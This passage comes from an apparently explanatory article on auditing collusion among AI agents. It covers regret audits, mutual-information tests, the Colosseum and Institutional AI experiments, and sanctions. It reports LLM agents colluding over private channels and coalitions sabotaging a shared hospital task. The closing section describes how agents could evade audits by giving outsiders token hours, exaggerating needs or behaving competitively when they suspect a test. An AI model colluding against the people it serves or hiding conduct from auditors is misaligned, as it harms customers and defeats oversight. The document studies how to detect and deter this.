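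The audit has a more basic problem when agents share a resource. If A could win two votes by offering 61 hours for each and keep 178 for itself, but keeps to equal shares, it also passes up a gain. Regret measures restraint, which can harm customers in a market but may be what a company wants when its agents divide a budget.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay high even if one seller passes a regret audit and neither seller threatens the other. The first seller can use any learning algorithm whose regret approaches zero. The second draws its price from the same probability distribution in every round, whatever the first seller does.

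For example, suppose both sellers offer the same product and have no costs, and customers buy from the cheaper seller and will pay up to 1. The second seller picks its price at random, never charging less than 0.37 and charging at least p with probability 0.37/p for any p between 0.37 and 1. If the first seller charges just under p, it makes a sale with probability 0.37/p, so it earns about 0.37 on average whatever p is. The second seller can then adjust its probabilities slightly so that the first seller earns the most by charging just under 1. The first seller learns to charge that price, and the second undercuts it in 63% of rounds, also earning about 0.37 on average.

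Customers then pay about 0.74 on average, although competition would drive the price close to zero. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also report numerical results suggesting that prices can stay at or above about 74% of the monopoly level. They prove that, with suitable probabilities, neither seller could gain by switching algorithms. They conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without explicit threats.

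Hartline and colleagues reply that the second seller would fail their audit. In the example, it could earn nearly 1 in every round by charging slightly less than the first seller, so its regret is about 0.63. They add that two sellers can't both have vanishing calibrated regret while keeping prices above the competitive level.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, argues that this isn't collusion at all, because only one of the sellers behaves non-competitively. That seems right, since the first seller isn't passing up any gain. But the high prices cost customers just as much. Hartline concedes that regulators may struggle to distinguish a seller that manipulates the market from one that prices naively, and concludes that they must regulate both. The audit therefore protects customers only if it covers every seller. If it exempted small firms, for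 example, one of them could do what the second seller does.

### Testing whether agents act together

An auditor can also measure how much one agent's actions reveal about another's. The mutual information between two agents' actions, X and Y, is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log₂[p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))],

where the sum covers every pair of actions. Suppose B and C each vote yes half the time. If they vote independently, the mutual information is 0 bits. If they always vote the same way it is 1 bit, and if they agree nine times out of ten it is about 0.53.

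The calculation requires matched records of both agents' actions but no information about their costs or aims, so it is easy to apply, but the result is hard to interpret. B and C may vote alike because both reject small offers, or because they run the same model. Hartline and colleagues argue that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid correlated prices. For example, hotels in a business district all face higher demand during the week and can raise their prices at the same time without colluding.

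Comparing votes only on similar offers would remove some of these innocent causes, but it leaves fewer votes in each comparison, and small samples make independent agents look connected. For example, two sellers that choose independently among 15 prices would appear to share about 0.14 bits of mutual information after 1,000 rounds.

The test can also miss the most stable collusion. If two sellers always charge 1.93, neither price varies, so the mutual information between them is zero. The test is more useful while agents are still settling on an arrangement or after something has disturbed it.

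### Comparing the outcome with what the company wanted

A company that sets agents a common task can compare what they did with what it wanted. *Colosseum* does this in three simulated workplaces. In one, agents acting for software engineers each claim a task. The shared score rises with the number and priority of the tasks they claim, and falls with the cost of the work and with duplicate claims. In another, hospital departments schedule patients while a separate provisioner agent distributes supplies. In the third, agents arrange meetings so as many people as possible can attend.

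The agents exchange messages and then act. The researchers can calculate the score for any combination of actions, so they can check what would have happened if a coalition had acted differently. Overall regret is the shortfall from the best possible score. An agent's own regret is how much more it could have contributed to its part of the score by changing only its own action. Coalition regret is the average of the members' own regrets. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the coalition regret.

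In a pricing audit, sellers with high regret are suspicious because they pass up sales to keep prices high. Among engineers' agents, low regret is suspicious instead, because a coalition may have achieved it by taking the best tasks and leaving outsiders with worse ones.

This measure would miss the trio at the Monday meeting. If A, B and C reject everything D and E propose, neither D nor E can get more hours by acting differently, so their regret is zero even though they get nothing. An auditor would also have to look at how many hours each department received and what the company lost as a result.

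### Agents that collude only on paper

*Colosseum* gave two agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with runs that had only a public channel. The private channel had no clear effect on what the agents did. The pair's advantage increased by an average of 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. It increased in 11 of the 19 models tested, but that count includes any increase, however small, and about half the models would show one by chance.

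It did affect their messages, which a language model rated 0.51 points higher for collusion on average, on a scale from 0 to 5 (interval 0.35 to 0.71). The researchers also ran GPT-4.1-mini from 50 starting points instead of 10 and found a significant increase in advantage. But they had chosen that model because its effect looked large in the first experiment, so the result needs repeating.

When the agents were told to maximise the pair's joint reward, the rating rose by at least one point in 15 of 19 models. But models with higher ratings didn't tend to gain a larger advantage. Some agents planned to collude but then chose actions that didn't help them, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Agents running on Kimi-K2 left better options unused even when allowed to act first. In some tests of persuasion, coalition members pursued the same task and got in each other's way, which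 more than doubled their regret.

An auditor who relied on messages would therefore accuse some agents that did no harm. The ratings may also partly reflect how agents write. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tersely, and its rating didn't change when it got a private channel. Models with higher ratings, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, were wordier and more willing to coordinate. Human raters agreed reasonably well with the language model on whether collusion had occurred, but less well on whether agents had tried to influence others' decisions on other channels.

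Monitoring messages can also miss collusion. Agents that learn to collude by watching each other's votes don't have to write anything about it, and the reasons they state may not be what produced their actions.

Reading messages can still help to prevent collusion. In another *Colosseum* experiment, a monitor read the private messages of GPT-5.4-mini agents that had been told to collude, and reported any joint plans on the public channel. The coalition's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The agents discussed their plans openly enough for the monitor to find them, but agents that expect their messages to be read may not.

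The damage a coalition could do depended on who was in it. In the hospital, coalitions that included the provisioner and were told to sabotage the shared task raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without sabotage, regret was usually below 0.10. Coalitions of ordinary departments generally did less damage, so an auditor with limited time should watch the agents that control what others need.

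All these tests assume that the auditor knows who belongs to the coalition. A coalition can be any group of at least two agents that leaves out at least one, so five agents can form 25 coalitions and 20 agents can form more than a million. An auditor who checked them all would find many that looked suspicious by chance.

### Written rules and sanctions

If an auditor can't prove that agents have agreed to collude, the company can still penalise patterns in their behaviour. *Institutional AI* tests this in the two-good market from Lin and colleagues, where firms can avoid competition by each specialising in one good. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions: no rule against collusion, a prohibition in the agents' prompts, and a program that checked the public record of each firm's output and imposed sanctions.

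The program looked for firms changing output together, output levels staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a good, and firms specialising. A first violation led to a warning, and further violations to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit and eventually to suspension. Firms that returned to competitive patterns could earn credits to reduce their penalties. Every round, the agents received a notice explaining their status and how to improve it.

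The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe):

| Condition | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44% |
| Sanctions | 1.82 | 6% |

Sanctions lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The written rule had inconsistent effects. Grok-4 Fast's score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiment, by contrast, an instruction to avoid collusion brought GPT-5-mini's prices down almost to cost. A written rule may work better when the model can easily identify violations. A high price is easier to recognise as collusion than a firm's decision to specialise in the good it makes more cheaply.

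The sanctions follow a simple condition. If p is the chance that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the cost of the sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion, a firm has no reason to collude when

pS ≥ Δπ.

In this market, each firm earns 1,800 a round if the firms divide the goods completely, about 356 more than under competition. A fine of 35% of the collusive profit is 630, so it would deter a firm if the chance of being fined were at least about 57% per round. With a fine of 100%, a 20% chance would be enough. The sanctions didn't fully deter the agents in the experiment, since 81 of the 90 runs with sanctions included at least one warning or penalty.

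The experiment doesn't show whether the fines mattered or whether the notices alone were enough. Unlike the written prohibition, which was a fixed text, each notice gave an agent the program's assessment of that agent's conduct. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would help separate the two effects.

The average scores also probably overstate the success of the sanctions. The program punished concentration and specialisation, and the researchers used the same two measures to score collusion. If both firms made equal amounts of each good but restricted total output to the monopoly level, customers would pay the monopoly price, yet the run would score 0. The check for unusually similar output might still catch this. Total profits fell by 16% compared with the runs without a rule, but partly because of the fines. Prices would have been a better measure of how much customers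 gained.

### What to record

The company can't recover most of the evidence for these tests later, so it has to decide in advance what to keep. For the Monday meeting, a useful record would include:

- every proposal and vote, including failed ones, with the lottery's choice of proposer
- what each agent could see when it acted, including its messages and memory
- the options each agent had and, if it chose at random, their probabilities
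- each department's needs and deadlines, stated before the bargaining begins
- the version of each model and its instructions, with saved states from which the auditor can restart the agents.

Recording needs in advance makes it harder for an agent to invent an urgent deadline to explain its votes. Hartline and colleagues similarly suggest that suppliers of pricing software could be required to log the costs that sellers enter. In *Institutional AI*, the program can add entries to the log, but nobody can remove them. The auditor should also hide the detailed record from the agents where possible, so that colluders can't use it to police each other.

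### How agents could adapt to a test

Agents that know how the auditor measures collusion may hide it and keep the benefits. If the auditor counts only how often each agent is in the winning coalition, A, B and C could include D and give it a token hour. If the auditor compares hours with stated needs, they could exaggerate their needs. They could also behave competitively whenever they suspect a test, or divide the hours equally but keep the most useful times of day for themselves.

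The company can make this harder by testing at unpredictable times, using more than one measure, and checking departments' stated needs against the work they do. It could also keep its exact thresholds secret, but sanctions deter agents only if the agents know what kind of conduct is punished. *Institutional AI* publishes its rules for this reason and acknowledges that agents may learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

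A test can be useful even if colluders learn to pass it, as long as passing makes them give up much of what they gain by colluding. Suppose A, B and C could avoid suspicion only by giving D and E a total of 60 hours a week. Each of the three would then have 80 hours instead of 100, and its gain over an equal share would fall from 40 hours to 20.
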